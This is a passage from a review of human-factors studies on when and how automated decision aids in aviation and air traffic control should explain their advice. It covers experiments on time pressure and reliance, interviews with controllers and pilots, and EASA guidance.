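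The effect of risk itself is uncertain. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues used a similar system of payments with 73 students and found no effect on how often the students rejected wrong advice. The effect of telling a crew that a decision is important may therefore depend on the task or on how real the stakes feel.

### Explaining before the task or during it

Instructions can explain how an aid works before time pressure begins. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, describe two experiments in which students steered a simulated ship away from another ship. An aid called Caskade recommended a left turn, a right turn or no change, and the student then had 8 seconds to act. The researchers did not vary this limit.

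Caskade was a simple rule-based aid. For each direction, it gave up to one penalty point for each of three factors: passing too close, making a long detour and breaking the navigation rules, which favour turning right to pass behind the other ship. It then recommended the direction with the lower total. In the first experiment, 72 students learned in advance which factors it considered, but not how it scored them. The aid was wrong on 4 of the 32 occasions when it should have recommended a particular turn.

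Knowing the factors helps most with a left turn, which looks like a mistake to someone who has just learned the rules. A student who knows that Caskade takes the rules into account can see the left turn as a deliberate exception without spending any of the 8 seconds reading about it.

Pharmer and colleagues compared the results with an earlier study of the aid. Students accepted 72% of correct turn recommendations, up from 66%, and 61% of correct left turns, up from 48%. They also followed 68% of the wrong recommendations, down from 85%. This is what good trust calibration should produce, but the comparison has several weaknesses:

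- The earlier version of Caskade did not take the navigation rules into account, so the aid had changed as well as the instructions.
- The students in the two studies were different people, and each of those in the new experiment saw only four wrong recommendations.
- The paper's introduction gives higher acceptance rates for the earlier study, 71% overall and 63% for left turns. Compared with those, the new rates show no real improvement.

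The second experiment had a proper comparison group. All 56 students received the same kind of instructions, and about half also saw Caskade's confidence, as a percentage, next to each recommendation. Seeing the confidence made no significant difference to how often students followed the aid or how far they stayed from the other ship. When the aid was wrong, students who saw its confidence followed it 61% of the time, compared with 51% for those who did not. With groups this small, the true effect could be anything from a drop of about 7 percentage points to a rise of about 26.

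The percentages also understated how much the aid's reliability varied:

| Difficulty | Confidence shown | Advice that was right |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 65–69% | About 59% |
| Moderate | 70–74% | 73% |
| Easy | 75–80% | 100% |

Students could not have known that advice shown with 78% was always right, and 66% looked only slightly worse. Students in both groups followed the aid less on hard problems anyway, perhaps because they noticed it made more mistakes on them.

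The instructions gave the aid's criteria and the screen gave its confidence, so the experiments compared different kinds of information as well as different times. They therefore don't show whether explanations work better in the instructions than on the screen. A fair test would give the same information to one group before the task and to another during it. There is still a good practical argument for using the instructions when the information stays the same, as Caskade's three factors did, because nobody has to read it again under pressure.

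### The effect of a visible timer

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues studied overreliance in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023). Online participants acted as doctors for sick aliens. They used a list of logical rules to work out which medicine suited each alien's symptoms, and had 20 minutes to solve as many of these puzzles as possible. A simulated aid recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time, and a wrong one 20% of the time.

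Every recommendation came with a short explanation, which named an intermediate symptom that pointed to the medicine. Participants could easily check this symptom against the rules. Some people saw this advice from the start, while others saw it only after giving their own answer. For about half the participants, the screen also showed how much of the 20 minutes remained and counted down a recommended 60 seconds for each puzzle. They could keep working on the puzzle after the minute ran out.

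The main experiment had 316 participants. A best answer scored 1 and an inferior one 0.5, and the table shows the averages without and with the timers:

| | Accuracy score | Seconds per puzzle | Poor advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 0.66 → 0.51 | 86 → 44 | – |
| Advice from the start | 0.77 → 0.74 | 76 → 41 | 41% → 59% |
| Advice after own answer | 0.79 → 0.76 | 79 → 55 | 36% → 44% |

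"Poor advice" here includes inferior medicines as well as wrong ones, so it is broader than overreliance as defined earlier.

The timers made everyone faster. People with advice from the start lost little accuracy, but they followed poor advice more often (p = .008). In 100 puzzles, about 40 recommendations were poor, and participants followed roughly 24 of them instead of 16. The average score hardly shows this, partly because an inferior medicine still earned half a point. In aviation, following a few more wrong advisories could matter far more than a small change in average accuracy.

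This result also limits the argument that people will reject wrong advice if the explanation is easy to check. The explanations were easy to check, but participants still followed more poor advice when they felt hurried. However, every recommendation had an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether overreliance would have risen more or less without explanations.

In an earlier experiment with 159 people, Swaroop and colleagues switched the timers on and off every five minutes. After working with the timers, people tended to keep working fast when the timers were off. Crews who train only in rushed scenarios might also hurry in situations that leave time to think, although nobody has tested this.

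Time pressure also reduces accuracy when there is no explanation to read. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, people searching luggage images without explanations were right 90.4% of the time under low time pressure and 83.7% under high time pressure, mostly because they missed more target items. They did slightly worse with an aid than without one.

### What applies to trained crews

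The finding most likely to apply to pilots and controllers is that explanations do not fully replace time. Even experts need some minimum time to look and compare before each decision. The sizes of the effects are much less likely to carry over, because students differ from pilots and controllers in skill, workload, the aids they use and the consequences of their mistakes.

Choosing a vehicle resembles choosing a diversion airport, because both involve weighing several criteria, but the same time limit may be less restrictive for an expert, who may see at a glance what a student has to calculate. Practice with the display also affects the benefit. In the second experiment by Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, which involved 88 students, high transparency made no difference in the first block of 50 missions but improved both accuracy and speed by the last block. Trained crews could therefore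 benefit more than beginners, provided they have practised with the explanation display. Tatasciore and colleagues note that experts in more realistic simulations, such as nuclear power plant control and ship navigation, have generally performed better with transparency. This supports a benefit for experts, though not necessarily at short time limits.

Other tasks probably reduce the benefit. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues say that, in earlier work, transparency did not offset the harm from doing a second task at the same time, just as it did not offset the shorter time limit. In *The Effects of Automation Transparency and Reliability on Task Shedding* (Lehman, 2019), explanations did not make people trust an aid more or hand a task over to it more often. Some kept control even when this made them run out of time. Lehman suggests that the main task was too demanding for participants to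 use anything beyond the recommendation. A busy controller may be in a similar position even with two minutes before a conflict, because other traffic takes up much of that time.

The laboratory aids were also wrong far more often than an aid in service should be. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, compared a more reliable aid with a less reliable one. Participants accepted 94% of correct advice with high transparency and 88% with medium transparency, and the improvement was larger with the less reliable aid. People already tend to accept correct advice from a reliable aid, so an explanation has less room to help. With high transparency, participants using the more reliable aid rejected less of its wrong advice than those using the less reliable one. They may have thought the explanation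 less worth checking because the aid was usually right, even though its mistakes were just as visible.

The students also risked only part of a bonus of up to 30 Australian dollars, and an extra second of checking carried no penalty if they answered before the limit. When two aircraft are converging, even a delay well within the limit can mean the controller has to order a larger turn.

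## Are explanations read, and who should decide when they appear?

Researchers know little about how often pilots and controllers read explanations during live work. In a laboratory task, students who could choose whether to see a detailed explanation opened it on about two missions in five. Having the choice made them no more accurate than seeing the explanation every time. In an interview study, all eight controllers wanted explanations for writing reports, but seven did not want one when the advice matched their own plan. Omitting the explanation in that case saves time, but the controller and the aid may have made the same mistake.

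### Unread, unused or unnecessary

If an experiment records only acceptance and response time, researchers can't tell whether controllers read an explanation or why they accepted the advice. Suppose three controllers are advised to turn an aircraft by 15 degrees, with "6.6 miles" shown next to the advisory, and all three accept after eight seconds. The first never looked at the figure. The second read it but accepted the turn because the aid had been right all morning. The third had already planned the same turn and estimated the gap, so the figure added nothing.

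Each case calls for a different change. If controllers don't look at the figure, moving it closer to the aircraft might help. If they look but don't use it, showing other information might help, and if they don't need it, the designer can leave it out.

An eye tracker records where a person looks and for how long, so it can identify an explanation that nobody looked at. At about four words a second, reading a 20-word explanation takes 5 seconds, so someone who looks at it for one second hasn't read all of it. But looking times are hard to interpret. A long look may mean careful checking or confusion, and a glance is enough to take in a single figure. People can notice a large red area without looking straight at it.

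An experimenter can test whether people use the explanations they look at by changing the explanation and keeping the advice the same. If the experimenter changes the separation shown for an advised turn to 4.2 miles, less than the required 5, a controller who relies on that figure should refuse the turn or look again. To find out whether the controller needed the figure at all, the experimenter has to record the controller's plan before the advice appears. But stating a plan takes time and may make the controller more attached to it.

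There is little eye-tracking evidence on how people use explanation displays in aviation. Even for the laboratory vehicle task, Tatasciore and colleagues say that future studies need eye tracking, or displays that hide each piece of information until the user uncovers it. These displays would let researchers log what people opened and for how long, but the extra effort might discourage people from opening the information.

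The evidence comes mostly from what people click, and it suggests that they often neglect explanations they have to open. Several pilots in Ternus's diversion study forgot that they could open the explanation pages. In Bijsterbosch's experiment, three of the eight people who could click on a red zone to see its cause never did so in the measured runs. These records don't show how long people looked at an explanation or what they looked at less as a result. The closest evidence on what they looked at less is that NASA's pilots looked at other airports half as often when they saw a reassuring risk estimate.

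### What people do when they can choose

Tatasciore and colleagues had good reason to expect that letting people choose would help. People pay attention to information they think is valuable, so someone who asks for an explanation should study it more carefully than someone who gets it automatically. They tested this in two experiments with an aid that was right on 80% of missions. Each student completed 50 missions with the brief display, 50 with the detailed one and 50 with a choice between them.

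| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 73 | 88 |
| Time limit | 24 seconds, after a 6-second preview | 30 seconds |
| When students could choose | Before seeing the advice | At any time during the mission |
| Missions with the detailed display, when they had a choice | 39% | 43% |
| Students who never chose it | 12 | 21 |
| Students who always chose it | 4 | 12 |

These percentages are upper limits on how often students read the explanation, since they may have opened it without reading it. Students also varied widely around these averages. In the second experiment, about a quarter never opened the detailed display, and one in seven opened it every time.

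Students chose the detailed display more often for missions they expected to be hard. In the first experiment, they rated difficulty from 1 to 10 during the preview. The average was 5.5 for missions where they later chose the detailed display and 3.9 for the others. Higher stakes made no significant difference. Students chose it on 40% of high-risk missions and 37% of low-risk ones. The stakes were only part of a cash bonus, but the result is a reason to doubt that people will open an explanation just because a decision is important.

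Letting students choose did not improve their accuracy. In the first experiment, they accepted 88% of right advice with the brief display, 91% when they could choose and 92% with the detailed display. Their rejection of wrong advice did not differ significantly, and neither did d′, which measures how well they told right advice from wrong. In the second experiment, students who could choose again accepted more right advice than with the brief display (p = .02). They accepted slightly less than with the detailed display, but that difference was not quite significant (p = .053).

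One reason may be that the detailed display did little to improve d′ in these experiments, except in the last part of the second one, so letting people choose when to see it could add little. The timing of the choice probably mattered too. Students in the first experiment chose before they saw the advice, so they could judge how hard a mission was but not whether the advice looked wrong. The aid could presumably make a mistake on a mission that looked easy, and someone who opened the explanation only for hard missions would then have had no help in spotting the mistake.

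Students may also have misjudged the difficulty or their own ability. Tatasciore and colleagues suggest showing people a difficulty score, perhaps adjusted to their performance on similar missions without the aid. Such a score would help people identify hard decisions, but not necessarily wrong advice.

Choosing also takes some effort. In the first experiment, students rated their workload higher after missions with a choice than after missions without one, even though half as many missions offered a choice. In the second experiment, workload did not differ significantly. Students saw the brief display by default and could get more with one click, which is probably the better design.

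The experiments can't show whether the explanation helped on the missions where students chose it, because those missions were harder. Suppose students without the explanation are right on 90% of easy missions and 70% of hard ones, and the explanation raises both figures by 5 percentage points. If they open it only on hard missions, they will be right 75% of the time with it and 90% without it, so a simple comparison would suggest that it hurts their accuracy even though it helps.

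Neither experiment tested choice under severe time pressure. Students in a similar experiment took about 12 seconds per decision, so most could probably meet a limit of 24 or 30 seconds. They also had no other task, and the detailed display appeared immediately without covering anything important. A busy controller might open the display less often.

However, people sometimes open most explanations. Tatasciore and colleagues describe an earlier vehicle study in which participants asked for more detail on 68% of trials. These participants decided faster than people who had to step through all the information in a fixed order, and were about as accurate. Letting people choose may therefore save time compared with making them read everything, even if it does not improve their decisions.

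### What controllers say they need

Fennedy and colleagues interviewed eight licensed controllers from four countries, who had an average of 7.8 years' experience. Each controller imagined working a busy sector at peak traffic, where an AI system had detected a conflict and proposed turning one aircraft and changing the altitude of another.

The researchers then went through 11 goals in random order. For each, they asked whether the controller would accept the advice, whether the controller would need an explanation and, if so, what it should contain. They had adapted the goals from a framework for quite different decisions, such as estimating house prices and predicting the risk of diabetes.

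| Goal | Controllers who wanted an explanation |
|---|---|
| Write a report | 8 of 8 |
| Tell a supervisor why an action was the safest | 7 of 8 |
| Learn from the aid | 6 of 8 |
| Understand why similar conflicts got different advice | 6 of 8 |
| Resolve a disagreement with the aid | 4 of 8 |
| Adjust the advice slightly | 4 of 8 |
| Balance this conflict against traffic in another sector | 4 of 8 |
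| Decide whether to trust an unfamiliar aid | 1 of 8, and 2 more on request |
| Follow advice that matches their own plan | 1 of 8, on request |

The other two goals were to make sure the advice was safe and to detect bias, such as always dealing with the higher aircraft first. Controllers expressed a strong need for explanations for these goals too, though Fennedy and colleagues don't say how many did.

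The unanimous demand for explanations in reports makes sense because the controller has to describe how a conflict developed, what was done about it and what might have worked better, and no aircraft are waiting while the controller writes. Controllers expected the aid to save them work. One pointed out that people struggle to express themselves clearly after a shock, and the aid could give a more objective account.

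Two controllers also liked the idea that the aid could word a report to protect them. This would be a serious drawback for an investigator, who needs to know what the controller knew at the time. If the controller never opened the explanation, a report based on it could give a sound reason that played no part in the decision.

The demand for explanations also did not match the importance of the goals. The controllers ranked ensuring safety at the top, and writing reports and talking to supervisors near the bottom. The differences between rankings were not significant (p = .098), but a test with only eight controllers could have missed real differences. The clearest demand was therefore for explanations that can wait until controllers have finished handling the traffic.

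All eight controllers said they would accept advice that matched their own plan, and most felt they already knew the reason for it. When they disagreed with the advice, they were more likely to reject it than accept it. One said an explanation was mostly unnecessary for advice they were rejecting anyway, while another said an explanation could completely change the decision. An explanation could thus be useful when controllers disagree with the advice, but not all of them would read it.

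Zhang, Liu and Hußmann (2021) found a similar preference when they interviewed four experienced pilots, three of them test pilots, for *Pilot Attitudes Toward AI in the Cockpit*. The pilots wanted an aid to explain its suggestions especially when these differed from what they expected. Pilots already monitor their instruments in much the same way. One interviewee did not care whether the hydraulic pressure was 260 or 280 bar as long as it was in the green range.

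Both studies are better evidence of what people want than of what they would read. The participants had no traffic to handle during the interviews, and a controller who asks for explanations in an interview may ignore them when the sector is busy.

### When agreement hides a mistake

A designer could follow these preferences and show an explanation only when the advice differs from the user's own plan, but then no explanation would appear when the user and the aid make the same mistake. Suppose the controller misses the aircraft about to cross at 33,000 feet and plans to climb another aircraft to that altitude, and the aid also misses it and recommends the same climb. The controller takes the advice as confirmation and becomes more confident in the plan.

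Mistakes shared by the controller and the aid may be fairly common. The two often rely on the same radar data, so an outdated altitude can mislead both. An aid trained on controllers' past decisions may also have learned their bad habits.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 advisories are wrong, and 25 of the wrong ones match what the controller had planned.

| | Advisories | Wrong advisories | Chance that the advice is wrong |
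|---|---|---|---|
| Advice matches the controller's plan | 800 | 25 | 3.1% |
| Advice differs from the controller's plan | 200 | 25 | 12.5% |

Disagreement is a useful warning here, because the advice is four times as likely to be wrong. To compare the two policies, take the values from the earlier expected-value model, in which reading an explanation costs 0.4 units and saves an average of 20 when the advice is wrong. If controllers read every explanation they see, the net benefit for the 1,000 advisories is:

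| | Explain every advisory | Explain only when the plans differ |
|---|---|---|
| Enough time to read | +600 | +420 |
| Reading sometimes causes a missed deadline | −400 | +220 |

The second row adds 1 unit to the cost of each explanation, as in the earlier model. With enough time, explaining every advisory is better because it catches some of the shared mistakes. With a tight deadline, the time spent reading explanations of agreed plans outweighs the benefit of those catches. The example probably overstates the benefit of explaining everything, since people may be less willing to find fault with their own plan.

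The system also needs information about what the controller was planning. It could require the controller to enter a plan before seeing the advice, but that takes time. In the online experiment with sick aliens, people under time pressure took about a third longer per puzzle when they had to answer first. The system could instead predict the plan from past behaviour, but MAHALO's personal advisories show how difficult that is. It could wait until the controller rejects the advice, but the controller may then have no time to reconsider.

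### Comparing the options

Low confidence could also trigger an explanation. The experiment in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* did not test this, because the level of explanation did not depend on the aid's confidence, but its figures give a rough idea of which recommendations would be explained. The aid was right on 60% of "somewhat confident" missions, 90% of "highly confident" ones and 75% overall, so half of its recommendations must have been labelled "somewhat confident", and these included about four-fifths of its mistakes.

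Showing the detailed explanation only with the lower confidence label would have halved the number of explanations and still covered most of the mistakes. But the explanation in that experiment mainly helped students accept correct advice, and 60% of the correct advice carried the higher label, so this rule would have removed the explanation from much of the advice where it helped. It would also miss mistakes that the aid makes with high confidence, such as those caused by an aircraft missing from its data.

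A trigger could also depend on the user's trust. *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, which used the vehicle task, tested a prompt that appeared when a participant's trust was inappropriate. The prompt told participants to take their time and check the display carefully. Misplaced trust is much easier to identify in a laboratory than in a control room, because an experimenter knows which advice is right. Advice to slow down is also little help to someone who has only seconds to act.

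Any automatic trigger can interrupt people at a bad moment. The pilots interviewed by Zhang, Liu and Hußmann worried about "clumsy automation", which reduces workload when it is already low and adds to it when it is high. One warned that alerts prepared for a mission may no longer fit when the mission changes. Explanations triggered by departures from the plan would appear most often during a diversion or an emergency, when the crew is busiest.

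An explanation on request avoids that problem. Controllers suggested a "Why?" button that would bring up a short text or highlight the relevant traffic. One wanted explanations at least two to three minutes before a conflict alert, which would be at least four to five minutes before the conflict if the alert gives two minutes' warning. Fennedy and colleagues also suggest a short menu so that users can give their reason for asking, such as concern about the safety margin. The menu would make the answer more relevant but add a step.

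| When the explanation appears | Main cost | Main way it fails | Test under time pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| With every advisory | Screen space and attention each time | Users stop looking at it | Yes, with limits of 12 and 25 seconds |
| On request | Deciding whether to open it | Users leave it closed when wrong advice looks right | Partly, with fixed limits of 24 and 30 seconds |
| When the user disagrees | Finding out the user's plan | It misses shared mistakes | None in these experiments |
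| When the aid's confidence is low | Interruptions | It misses confident mistakes | Only of the confidence indication, in simulated icing |
| In training | Training time | It can't cover the current situation | Yes, with an 8-second limit, but no fair comparison |
| In debriefing | Staff time | It comes too late for that decision | None of its effect on later decisions |

Continuous support for diversions, which pilots could read before an emergency, falls between training and a display that appears with every advisory.

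Training and debriefing allow time for much longer explanations. Controllers recalled instructors who paused the simulator when traffic became too complex and explained the situation by talking and pointing at the radar screen. One controller said written instructions would take too long in fast-moving traffic. Some trainees learned better from a review afterwards, when they were less overwhelmed.

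Controllers wanted to replay particular moments after a shift, with the radar picture and the aid's explanation shown together. These reviews could catch mistakes that the controller and the aid both made, but only if they included some advisories on which the two had agreed. A review limited to rejected advice and near misses would miss those mistakes, just as explanations triggered by disagreement would.

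### What the European regulator asks for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects the detail and timing of an explanation to suit the user. Its March 2024 guidance, which Fennedy and colleagues quote, defines explainability as the ability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how an AI application produces its results, with appropriate detail and timing. The guidance distinguishes explanations for a system's users from those for its designers and auditors.

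In *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September, EASA (2026) likewise says that the level of explanation should fit the safety and operational context. This is sensible, since a crew choosing an airport can use information that would only delay a response to a collision warning. But the paper sets no limit in words or seconds, which leaves the developer to decide how much explanation is appropriate.

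EASA's 2024 *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* is more specific about aids that work with the user as a partner. EASA says developers should make such an aid able to propose alternatives and support its positions. To do this, the aid should select which information to provide and how to present it. If it speaks, it should take turns, stay silent when necessary, and avoid interfering with the user's other conversations or activities, although an urgent message may interrupt.

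The guidance also describes a kind of explanation triggered when a spoken aid detects that the user has misunderstood something. The aid can then repeat the message, add context or give the reason. This could help a pilot who misheard an instruction. But if the aid's advice is wrong, it may classify the pilot's correct rejection as a misunderstanding, and the pilot would then have to listen to more arguments for bad advice.

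These requirements are not yet final. In November 2025, EASA published proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act. EASA (2026) then invited comments until 12 August on a new edition of the guidance, which also covers advanced automation that may operate without a person present. The September paper still describes both as proposals.

That paper comes close to asking for evidence that explanations work. It suggests that authorities ask how a developer has dealt with explanations and training, whether the person's role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations, and whether the validation evidence covers unusual conditions. It also warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. But it does not require developers to compare people's decisions with and without an explanation, or to show that anyone reads it. An authority that wanted this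 evidence could ask for a simulator trial with realistic time limits, a few wrong advisories and a record of where the pilots or controllers looked.
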